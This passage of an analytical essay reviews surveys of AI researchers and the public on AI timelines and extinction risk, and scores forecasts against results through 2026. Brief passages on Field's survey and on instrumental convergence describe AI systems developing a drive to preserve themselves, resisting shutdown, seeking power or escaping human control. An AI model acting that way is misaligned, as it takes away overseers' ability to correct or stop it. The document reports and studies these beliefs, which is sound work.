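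The new definition was easier to meet than the one from 2016, but the predicted date was no earlier. Either researchers had become slightly more cautious or, as the comparison with Walsh's experts also suggested, they paid little attention to the definition. The team also asked people who had answered in 2016 the original, stricter question again. Among the 49 whose answers they could match, the predicted date moved from 2062 to 2076, but with so few people that could easily be chance.

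Forecasts for particular tasks moved the other way. In 2016 researchers gave AI an even chance of writing a *New York Times* bestseller by 2059, and in 2019 they moved that date to 2034. Their forecast for a good performance in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, moved 29 years earlier. Forecasts for 13 of the 18 milestones moved closer, even though the 2019 respondents were predicting when somebody would publicly achieve each one, not just when it would be feasible, as in 2016.

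Zhang and colleagues found no significant link between the dates respondents gave for the milestones and the dates they gave for human-level AI. Respondents may have thought that none of these tasks was the real obstacle. "About 40 years" may also have been more a way of saying "far off" than a calculation, in which case new results would hardly affect it.

Respondents in 2019 gave AI an even chance of outplaying people across a standard set of Atari video games by 2024. The 2016 respondents had said 2033. Five or six months after the 2019 respondents answered, DeepMind announced that its AI had done so. But researchers did not always underestimate progress. The 2016 forecasts implied that about four of the milestones would be reached by the start of 2022, and two were.

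The 373 people who judged the long-run effects of such machines were mostly hopeful. The median respondent gave a 20% chance of an extremely good outcome and a 2% chance of an extremely bad one, "e.g., human extinction", down from 5% in 2016. Most of the 2019 respondents were judging a less powerful machine, which may have seemed less dangerous. People also favour round numbers when they estimate small risks, so a modest change in who answers can move the median from one round number to the next.

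### The AI Impacts survey of 2022

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) is a better guide to how opinions changed, because Katja Grace and Ben Weinstein-Raun kept nearly all the 2016 wording, including the strict definition of HLMI. They wrote to about 4,271 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021. Between 12 June and 3 August they received 738 replies, some partial, for a response rate of 17%.

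The aggregate forecast in 2022 gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) an even chance of arriving by 2059, two years earlier than the 2016 forecast of 2061. (Grace and colleagues later put the 2022 figure at 2060.) AI Impacts described the forecast as about eight years shorter because the wait had fallen from 45 years to about 37, but six of those eight years had passed between the surveys. GPT-3 came out in that period and seems to have made little difference to the forecast.

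The form of the question affected forecasts far more than the passing of six years did. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace (2022) reported that respondents asked to name years put an even chance of HLMI 29 years away, while those asked to name probabilities put it 46 years away. The headline date also left out the answers about automating every occupation, which Grace acknowledged made it too early as a summary of the whole survey. Grace and colleagues later published the date for automating every occupation as 2164.

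Respondents then assumed that HLMI would exist and divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The table includes the 2019 medians, although most 2019 respondents saw the looser definition.

| Outcome | Median, 2019 | Median, 2022 | Mean, 2016 | Mean, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% | 10% | 27% | 24% |
| On balance good | 27% | 20% | 30% | 26% |
| More or less neutral | 16% | 15% | 20% | 18% |
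| On balance bad | 10% | 10% | 14% | 17% |
| Extremely bad | 2% | 5% | 9% | 14% |

The median for the worst outcome was 5%, the same as in 2016, but the mean rose from 9% to 14%. According to AI Impacts, the share of researchers who gave that outcome at least a 50% chance grew from 3% to 9%. That growth could explain most of the rise in the mean. If six people in every hundred answered 60% instead of 5%, the mean would rise by 3.3 percentage points and the median would barely move.

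Respondents also differed widely around the median, even though they published at the same conferences and many must have used the same methods. A quarter of them put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero, and 48% put it at 10% or more.

Grace had come to think that "extremely bad" was ambiguous, since it might cover disasters well short of extinction. The 2022 survey therefore added two questions, each given to a different random group, and neither was conditional on HLMI existing. The median answer was 5% for the chance that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and 10% for the chance that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI.

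No one could consistently hold both views, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI might cause extinction. AI Impacts suggested that the discrepancy might be due to chance, or to people finding a specific story more believable than a general statement. Only 149 people answered the general question and 162 the one about control. Grace added that the middle of the answers was close to the boundary between 5% and 10%, so a few people could shift the median from one to the other.

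Opinion on safety research had changed much more. Sixty-nine per cent wanted society to prioritize it more, and the share who wanted "much more" had risen from 14% to 33%. AI Impacts used its 2016 definition of safety research, so a change of wording cannot explain this increase, as it might have explained the one in 2019.

AI Impacts also asked researchers again about Stuart Russell's argument on badly specified objectives. The share who placed this problem among the most important in the field rose from 5% in 2016 to 21%. The share who thought it less valuable to work on than other AI problems fell from 63% to 40%, while the share who thought it more valuable rose from 8% to 27%. Andrew Ng's view that such work was premature had lost a good deal of support but was still more common than the opposite view.

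Respondents did not expect HLMI much sooner than before, and hardly more of them accepted the argument for an intelligence explosion. In 2022, 54% thought the argument had at least about an even chance of being broadly correct, compared with 51% in 2016. Their growing support for safety research must therefore have had other causes. Problems with existing systems may be one, since making programs easier to interpret counted as safety research, but the survey did not include a question about reasons.

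### What language researchers thought, and thought others thought

The third survey, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), covered the people closest to the technology behind ChatGPT. It targeted active authors, meaning anyone with at least two papers in the previous three years at venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main professional body for natural language processing. Michael and colleagues counted 6,323 such people and heard from 327, about 5%.

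The survey's organisers recruited respondents through Twitter, mailing lists and stickers at a conference in Dublin, and by writing personally to 568 senior authors, rather than by contacting everyone on a list. Of the respondents, 37% had found the survey through Twitter and 73% worked in academia. Americans made up 58% of respondents but only 35% of the association's members.

Respondents agreed or disagreed, weakly or fully, with a series of statements. They had no neutral option but could say that a question was ill-posed or that they knew too little to answer, and the percentages exclude anyone who did. Michael and colleagues did not define AGI, because any definition would have annoyed someone, and told respondents to use the term as they thought the field should.

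Fifty-eight per cent of respondents agreed that understanding AGI and its risks and benefits should be a significant priority for NLP researchers, and 57% agreed that recent work on large models was a significant step towards AGI. Among those who thought AGI important, 74% saw progress towards it, compared with 37% of the others. Ben Goertzel's acquaintances had kept quiet about AGI in 2006, but a narrow majority of those who answered this survey thought that understanding it should be a priority.

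Thirty-six per cent of respondents found it plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Some said they would have agreed if the question had described something milder than nuclear war, so Michael and colleagues thought that 36% understated serious concern. Others objected to the claim that AI makes "decisions", because people choose its design, data and uses. The result can't be compared with the percentages from AI Impacts, because "plausible" has no fixed meaning and people may disagree about whether it covers a 1% risk.

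Agreement was higher among women (46%) and among people who considered themselves part of an under-represented minority (53%). Michael and colleagues suggested that these groups had seen more of the harm that AI already does. Eighty-seven per cent of respondents thought future NLP research would be good for the world on balance, and 23% of respondents both thought this and found a catastrophe plausible.

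Many also expected funding to fall sharply. Michael and colleagues defined an "NLP winter" as funding and jobs falling by at least half from their peak. Thirty per cent agreed that one would come within ten years, though only 7% agreed fully, and 62% expected one within 30 years. Not all of them expected the technology to disappoint. Some respondents thought NLP would merge with the rest of AI, and a few rich companies might also take over the research, leaving little for anyone else to do.

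After each group of statements, respondents also guessed what percentage of the field's active authors would agree with each statement, choosing from five ranges such as 40–60%. Michael and colleagues averaged the midpoints of these ranges and compared the result with the actual answers. They took the idea from surveys of professional philosophers.

An ordinary poll records what people believe about a subject, but not what they think their peers believe. If 20 of 100 researchers accept a claim, but the group guesses on average that 50 do, the group is wrong about its own field, whether or not the claim is true. Because of such mistakes, a young researcher may avoid a topic for fear that reviewers will dislike it, or waste half a paper defending an opinion that nearly everyone already holds.

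| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough for any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| Most NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 67% | 48% |
| The field should draw more on neighbouring sciences | 82% | 53% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some sense | 51% | 49% |
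| Releasing a system that people can easily misuse is unethical | 59% | 57% |

Respondents misjudged their colleagues' views most on scale, meaning the use of more computing power and data. They thought nearly half of their colleagues believed scale would be enough, but only 17% did. Enthusiasts for large models were prominent on Twitter and in industry, and many researchers seem to have thought these enthusiasts made up much more of the field than they did.

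The error may be smaller than it looks. Respondents with no idea what their colleagues think would probably choose the middle range, and the average guesses in the table all lie between 47% and 58%. Michael and colleagues mention this possibility. Such uncertainty could also explain why respondents seemed to know that their field was split over whether language models can understand.

The sample could also be unrepresentative, since the guesses were about all active authors and only a twentieth of those authors answered. But for the guess of 47% to be correct, about 49% of nonrespondents would have had to agree with the statement, nearly three times the share among respondents.

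The statement about scale was also very strong. A researcher who expected larger models to solve most important problems, but not all of them, had to disagree with it. If 57% saw large models as a significant step towards AGI and 83% denied that scaling alone would be enough, then at least 40% held both opinions. The published machine-learning researchers in AI Impacts' survey also gave hardware a lot of credit for past progress. Their median estimate was that there would have been 60% less progress if the cost of computing had fallen to a fifth of its initial level instead of a twentieth, but only 25% less if there had been half as many researchers over a decade.

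### Objections to the AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts has drawn the most criticism, because newspapers quoted its figures so widely. Several critics spoke to Scientific American for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* after the organisation's third survey, in 2023. That survey was larger but repeated most of the earlier questions, so most of the objections also apply to the 2022 survey.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI who had sat on its 2009 panel, read the questions and declined to take part. He said that many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", as in previous years. He particularly objected to questions that required respondents to assume HLMI would exist, because almost any answer could then support an alarming conclusion. This is a fair complaint about the five outcomes, but it doesn't apply to the two extinction questions of 2022, which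 didn't require this assumption and still had medians of 5% and 10%.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the AI Impacts survey and regretted it. He said that it encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen, and that such vague ideas distracted from more urgent problems. AI Impacts did describe one mechanism, Russell's, but only to ask whether it was an important problem. A respondent who gave extinction a 10% chance might have been thinking of a runaway machine, a war fought with AI or no particular cause.

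Grace answered that it was worth knowing whether most AI researchers considered existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should include the question. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a longer defence that deals mostly with the 2023 survey, Grace conceded that the numbers were rough estimates and not reliable forecasts. But Grace argued that governments have to act on some guess about the future, and that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than those of whoever is in charge.

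Other critics pointed out that AI Impacts had received funds from Open Philanthropy and other supporters of effective altruism, who had also paid for campaigns about AI's existential risks. The FTX Future Fund had encouraged the 2022 survey and would have helped pay for it if FTX had not gone bankrupt. Grace replied that money for such work was easy to find, so there was little reason to please any funder, and that much of it went to respondents to encourage more of them to answer.

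Sponsors can influence a survey without pressuring anyone, by funding researchers who already share their interests. This is more likely to affect which questions the researchers ask than how respondents answer them. Open Philanthropy also supported the 2019 survey, which produced the lowest figure for an extremely bad outcome. The NLP survey had support from Apple and from Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and over a third of its respondents found a catastrophe plausible.

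Margaret Mitchell, by then at the AI company Hugging Face, questioned who had answered the AI Impacts survey, which had not included the main conferences on AI and ethics. She had ignored an invitation, as she usually does when strangers email her to ask for more work, and suspected that the people who replied were more junior or more eager to be heard. The 2019 survey gives some support to her suspicion about seniority. Zhang and colleagues looked up 446 people who had not replied and found that 20% of them were doctoral students, compared with 33% of those who had. That comparison does not show whether junior researchers worry more about AI.

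The number of people who answered the extinction questions caused a separate dispute. In March 2023 the historian Yuval Noah Harari and two co-authors wrote in the *New York Times* that over 700 researchers had taken part in the survey, and that half of them saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similar. That finding came from the 162 people who received the question about control. Critics took the small number to mean that most respondents had refused to answer.

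Most of the 738 respondents were never shown the question, because AI Impacts gave each question to a random fraction of them so that it could ask more questions without making the survey longer. In 2023, people answered an average of 96% of the ordinary questions they saw. A random group of 162 can represent the 738, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points for a share near 50%. Harari and his co-authors should still have reported that only 162 people answered. They also left out the broader question, which had a median answer of 5%.

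### How far the findings can be trusted

The most serious doubt about the 2022 survey is that 83% of the people contacted did not reply. According to AI Impacts, only about 10% of respondents to the 2023 survey said that the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had particularly interested them. Those who had thought about the subject little or not at all gave the same median chance of extinction, 5%, as everyone else, so an excess of worried specialists cannot explain that figure.

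But the same result is also a reason to doubt that 5% reflects expert judgement. If people who can hardly remember thinking about a question give the same answer as people who have studied it, the answer may just be a common way of saying "unlikely, but not impossible". Respondents who are unused to probabilities may also write 5% when they mean something far smaller. Experts' estimates of this risk may vary less with the wording than those of college graduates, which had varied enormously, but they could still vary substantially.

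A little arithmetic shows how badly non-response could have misled AI Impacts in 2022. A quarter of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome no chance. For the median of everyone contacted to be zero, about 55% of those who did not reply would have had to say the same:

(50% − 17% × 25%) ÷ 83% ≈ 55%

That would be a very large difference between two groups of authors from the same conferences. A much smaller difference would be enough for the true median to be 1% or 2%, and Zhang and colleagues had found 2% three years earlier with slightly different wording. So the exact figure of 5% is weak evidence, but the claim that most of these researchers saw at least some risk is much more reliable.

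The surveys also disproved the idea, still common in 2022, that nobody who worked on AI took the danger seriously. Even if everyone who did not reply thought there was no risk, up to 8% of all the researchers contacted would have given an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. The growth in the most worried group, from 3% to 9%, is too large to be a sampling accident. It could partly reflect a change in who chose to answer, because there were more researchers concerned about AI safety by then and some knew of the survey.

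The best-supported finding of the period is that most researchers wanted more safety research. Two teams surveyed separate samples three years apart, using different definitions, and found 68% and 69% in favor. Neither asked what society should give up to fund the research.

The 2059 date is too imprecise to quote alone, because the estimates ranged from 2051 to 2164 depending on the question. A few months before ChatGPT, the typical machine-learning author did not expect machines to outdo people at everything before the middle of the century.

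## How the forecasts, fears and promises fared after 2022

By December 2026, machines still could not do every task better and more cheaply than people, but they had done several things that machine-learning researchers had expected to take decades. The heads of some AI companies were asking governments to limit how fast AI could advance.

### Six milestones

In 2016 AI Impacts asked researchers when each of 32 tasks would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year of deciding to try. The table gives the median answers for five of these tasks, in separate columns for researchers who named years and those who gave probabilities. Grace and colleagues added the table's sixth task in 2023, and its date is an aggregate forecast from both kinds of question.

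| Task | Even chance (group naming years) | Even chance (group giving probabilities) | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade and passes a plagiarism check | 2023 | 2036 | 2022–23, with ChatGPT and GPT-4 |
| Write clear Python code for simple jobs such as sorting a list | 2026 | 2026 | 2021, with OpenAI's Codex |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee | 2021–22 | Before 2026 | Late: robots could fold clothes by 2025, but slowly |
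| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2051 | 2066 | 2025 |
| Routinely find and prove theorems fit for the top journals | 2066 | After 2066 | 2026 for the proofs, though people still posed the best-known problems |
| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics without human help | 2050 (both) | 2050 (both) | 2026 |

Researchers' forecast for the essay task held up well. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had earned the top grade in Advanced Placement US History, a high-school exam that includes essays. Codex wrote sorting programs five years before the forecast date. But AI Impacts had imagined a program that saw only a description and a few worked examples, whereas Codex had trained on a large amount of human-written code.

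The forecast dates for mathematics were much too late. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam paper, on which the best human scored 90. Among researchers who named years in 2016, the median date for even a 10% chance of this was 2031. Their median date for a 10% chance of publishable theorems was 2026, so success there was a surprise, but they had not ruled it out. The 2023 forecast for such theorems was still 2045, and the 2022 respondents had predicted a similar wait.

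These tasks are not a representative sample, because the mathematical ones stand out for how early AI achieved them. Researchers were too optimistic about when AI would fold laundry, and by the start of 2022 AI had reached only about half as many of the 2016 milestones as the forecasts implied.

Two proofs from 2026 could count for the last row. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven $1 million Millennium Prize problems, showing that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI model, Claude, to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, and released it on 20 November. The Lean community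 certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Lean is a language in which computers check proofs.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the more famous problem, fits the survey's wording less well. Grace and colleagues specified that the machine must work "without more input from humans", but Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. OpenAI's agents came closer to meeting the condition. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge, but OpenAI denies having seen that work.

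Either way, the forecast was off by more than 20 years, and it did not improve as the date approached. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

Researchers were even more confident about their own jobs. Among those who gave probabilities in 2016, the median estimate of the chance that machines could replace AI researchers was 0% within ten years and 1% within 20. Ten years later, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that these companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". The companies may be wrong, but hardly anyone in 2016 expected them to believe this so soon.

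### Two predictions that came due

In March 2016, none of the 80 AAAI fellows who answered Oren Etzioni's poll chose "in the next 10 years" for when superintelligence would arrive. The poll used Nick Bostrom's definition, which covered scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. No machine met that definition by December 2026, so the fellows were right.

Their forecasts were not very risky, though, because each person picked only the likeliest period and might privately have given superintelligence a 40% chance of arriving by 2026. Nobody can score their answers about later periods yet.

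The American public's combined forecast in 2018 gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) an even chance of arriving by 2026. *High-level machine intelligence* defined the term for respondents as machines able to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person. Its one example was asking subtle common-sense questions, as a travel agent would. Chatbots now do that easily, but the definition also covers the work of electricians, nurses and cleaners. With a few weeks of 2026 left, machines could not do most of that work better than a typical person, so HLMI as defined had not arrived.

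That does not prove the public wrong, because a 50% forecast allows for either outcome. If a forecaster gives a hundred different events a 50% chance, about half should happen, but one outcome is very little evidence of accuracy. The same respondents gave a median chance of 70% by 2038, so later events could still support or undermine their forecasts.

For desk work, the public's forecast date looks much less naive than it did in 2018. Toby Walsh had wanted to manage the public's expectations because he assumed experts knew better. In mathematics, at least, the experts' forecast dates were decades too late.

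### Forecasts made after ChatGPT

Most newer forecasts, made by people who had already used chatbots, also underestimated how fast AI would progress. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, scored 18 months of these forecasts, including his own and those of superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
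|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest software tasks, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

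Todd's own forecasts for the first two had been higher than most. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. When a leader said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months.

Todd also recalled that in July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted the breakthroughs in mathematics, and that Gary Marcus had called this "pure fantasy". Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by December 2027. Schmidt was right about the result, but whether his prediction was hype at the time depends on the evidence he had in 2025.

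Todd had argued in early 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, so a finding that AI was moving faster than expected supports his earlier argument. He counted his own misses, and the figures are easy to check. But he chose which forecasts to score, and many of them concerned tests that AI companies work hard to pass. Most forecasters had expected little effect from AI on employment or economic output by 2026, and Todd agrees they were right.

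Shorter-term forecasts did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares predictions for the end of 2025 with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. On Cybench, a test of hacking skill, the median forecast was 62% and the actual score was 82%. Informed people could predict some of these scores quite well a year ahead, but they had more trouble judging how long the pace of progress would last.

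### Researchers changed the date more than the danger

On 30 May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. OpenAI's founding announcement had said only that AI might "damage society", and the 2015 open letter had not mentioned extinction. Yann LeCun signed the 2015 letter but not the 2023 statement.

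The third AI Impacts survey, run in October 2023, is a better guide to what the rest of the field thought than a list of signatures, because Grace and colleagues asked researchers most of the same questions as before and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%.

| Repeated question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
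| 50% chance that machines can do every occupation | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, mean | 9% | 14% | 9% |
| Machines vastly better than people within two years of HLMI, median | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Badly specified objectives are among the field's most important problems | 5% | 21% | 13% |
| Society should give AI safety research more priority | Just under half | 69% | 70% |

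The date by which researchers gave HLMI an even chance of arriving moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year. The form of the question can't explain this, because even respondents asked in the way that produces later dates put HLMI 34 years off in the later survey, less than the combined 2022 figure of about 37. The date researchers gave for the automation of their own job moved earlier by even more, about 22 years on one measure.

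Their estimates of the danger hardly changed. The median for an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, though the share who gave it at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. The medians for the two direct questions about extinction stayed at 5% and 10%, and a third version, limited to the next 100 years, also had a median of 5%. The stable medians suggest that fear of AI didn't depend mainly on how soon people expected it, since the expected date had moved by 13 years.

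Researchers were more worried about misuse. 86% said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years, and 73% said the same of authoritarian rulers controlling their populations. Grace and colleagues also asked about 11 traits the most advanced systems might have in 2043. More than four-fifths of respondents thought it likely that some systems would talk like an expert on most topics. Seeking power was the only trait whose median answer was below an even chance.

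It is less clear whether people who think about the subject a lot are more worried. In one table of the preprint, 71% of those who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. In another table, the median answer is 5% for both groups. The tables can't both be right, because if 71% of a group answer above 10%, the group's median must also be above 10%.

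### Why experts disagreed

Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked about the reasons behind these numbers. "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published machine-learning papers, and 111 answered. He defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

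Their opinions tended to fall into two groups. One group saw AI as a tool that its owners can control, and tended to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own and that someone can always switch them off. The other expected advanced AI to act more like an independent agent and to develop a drive to preserve itself. Overall, 35% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), academics averaged 2.93 on this statement and safety researchers 1.29.

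Seventy-seven per cent of respondents thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% thought people generally overstated those risks. At least a fifth must therefore have held both opinions, so respondents did not divide neatly into believers and sceptics. The two opinions are compatible, since a risk can be exaggerated and still deserve attention.

Field stresses that the least worried people knew the least about safety research. For example, 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. Instrumental convergence is the idea that machines with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. Field concludes that better explanations might change minds.

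Learning the vocabulary of AI risk might make researchers more worried, but the causes could also run the other way. Researchers who are already frightened have more reason to learn it than those who find the subject implausible. The sample also included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from an AI safety fellowship to which Field himself belonged. The survey is more useful for showing which beliefs go together than how common they are.

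By the autumn of 2026 some specialists were far more alarmed than the typical respondent had been in 2023. After a colleague resigned over similar concerns, a senior researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10% (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted the safety researcher Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on AI safety at both OpenAI and DeepMind, put the chance that "we all die" at about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026).

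These people have unusual expertise, but journalists and editors sought them out because of what they believed. In a wider survey that November, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). In 2023, 35% of Grace and colleagues' respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38% chose faster progress and 27% the current speed. Opinion has probably shifted, but the two results come from different surveys, so the size of the shift is uncertain.

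### The public by 2026

The best repeated survey question on American attitudes toward AI comes from the Pew Research Center. In 2021, 37% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. That share rose to 52% in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, then stayed about level through two more years of rapid progress in AI, at 50% in 2025, according to Pew's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025). The share who were more excited than concerned fell from 18% in 2021 to 10% in 2025.

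In an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 US adults, 53% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Yet 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. The 53% is not directly comparable with the 12% who expected an extremely bad outcome in 2018, because the 2018 respondents chose one outcome from a list. When pollsters simply asked whether AI was a threat, as many as 57% said yes even before ChatGPT.

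In October 2026, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the speed was about right and 8% thought it was too slow, as Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. About eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Nearly as many said the same about protecting workers, so the newer worry about control had not replaced the older one about jobs. A truck driver in Minnesota told Ortutay and Sanders he could picture driverless trucks running up and down the interstate day and night.

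CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. They were optimistic about scientific advances and concerned about jobs.

### What became of the promises

In October 2025 OpenAI abolished the cap on its investors' returns and turned its business into a public benefit corporation. Under the cap, an early investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft.

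The Foundation did keep the right to appoint the company's board. OpenAI had proposed in December 2024 to end the non-profit's control, but it dropped the plan after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. It also agreed to keep a safety committee with the power to halt a model's release. The committee resembles the "second key" that Sam Altman proposed in 2015, except that Altman is not a member.

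OpenAI won the case Elon Musk brought against it, but only because he sued too late. The verdict does not settle whether his account of what the founders promised is accurate.

OpenAI's most demanding promise was to stop competing with a careful rival that came close to AGI before OpenAI did. By 2026 several companies thought they were close to automating AI research, but OpenAI had not announced that any of them met the promise's conditions.

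Google and Anthropic also revised earlier promises. After the staff protest of 2018, Google pledged in its AI principles not to work on weapons or on surveillance that violated international norms. It removed that pledge in February 2025. Anthropic promised in 2023 to stop training more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to stop unilaterally, arguing that a pause by one careful company could leave careless ones in the lead.

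That argument may be correct, but Anthropic could have used it just as well in 2023, when it made the promise. It also closely resembles the reason all three companies gave for entering the field, that someone would build AGI anyway, and a company that reasons this way can always point to a rival as a reason not to stop.

### Asking governments for limits

From the summer of 2026, staff and leaders at the companies increasingly asked for rules that would bind everyone. In *Pacing the Frontier*, published in July, employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. They wrote that each company was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

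Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Demis Hassabis and Musk supported him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block dangerous training. He opposed a general pause but wanted companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

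On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that the two men would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. They proposed measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Kaplan replied that this measure misses much of what makes a model capable and would be easy to manipulate.

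David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The phrase means that an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage, for instance by supporting rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Ortutay and Sanders reported that Trump had opposed a slowdown because he feared it would help China.

The charge is plausible for some of these proposals. A compulsory $20 million assessment would matter little to a company with billions in revenue but could ruin a small one. But the waiting period and the limits on ability would first affect whichever company was ahead, giving its rivals time to catch up. Still, a leading company that feared being overtaken might welcome rules that held everyone in place. The proposals' effects would depend on details that nobody had written, such as which models they covered.

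Arguing about sincerity cannot settle the matter between the critics and the companies. Altman told Musk privately in 2015 that he would support all regulation, so his position in 2026 was not new. But a company gives up much less by asking for a law than by slowing down before there is one. An agreement would also be difficult to reach. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thought it could be harder to negotiate than the Cold War's nuclear arms treaties.

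### What fast progress can settle

Rapid progress is strong evidence against the claim that existing methods would not get far. Marcus thought deep learning was nearing its limits, and some researchers expected machines to first prove publishable theorems in the 2060s. These claims were about what machines could do, so they could be checked against later machines. Doubts that AI would cause human extinction are harder to test because they concern what would happen once very capable machines existed.

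The risk of extinction from AGI is the chance that AGI arrives multiplied by the chance that it causes extinction if it does. Suppose a worried researcher and a sceptic both raise their estimate of the chance of AGI within 20 years from 25% to 75%. If the worried researcher thinks AGI would have a 5% chance of causing extinction, their estimate of the overall risk rises from 1.25% to 3.75%. If the sceptic puts that chance at 0.1%, theirs rises from 0.025% to 0.075%.

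| | Overall risk before | Overall risk after |
|---|---|---|
| Worried researcher | 25% × 5% = 1.25% | 75% × 5% = 3.75% |
| Sceptic | 25% × 0.1% = 0.025% | 75% × 0.1% = 0.075% |

Progress has tripled both people's estimates, but they still differ by a factor of 50. The 2023 respondents reacted in much the same way. They forecast that HLMI would arrive sooner, but their median probability of an extremely bad outcome, assuming HLMI would exist, stayed at 5%.

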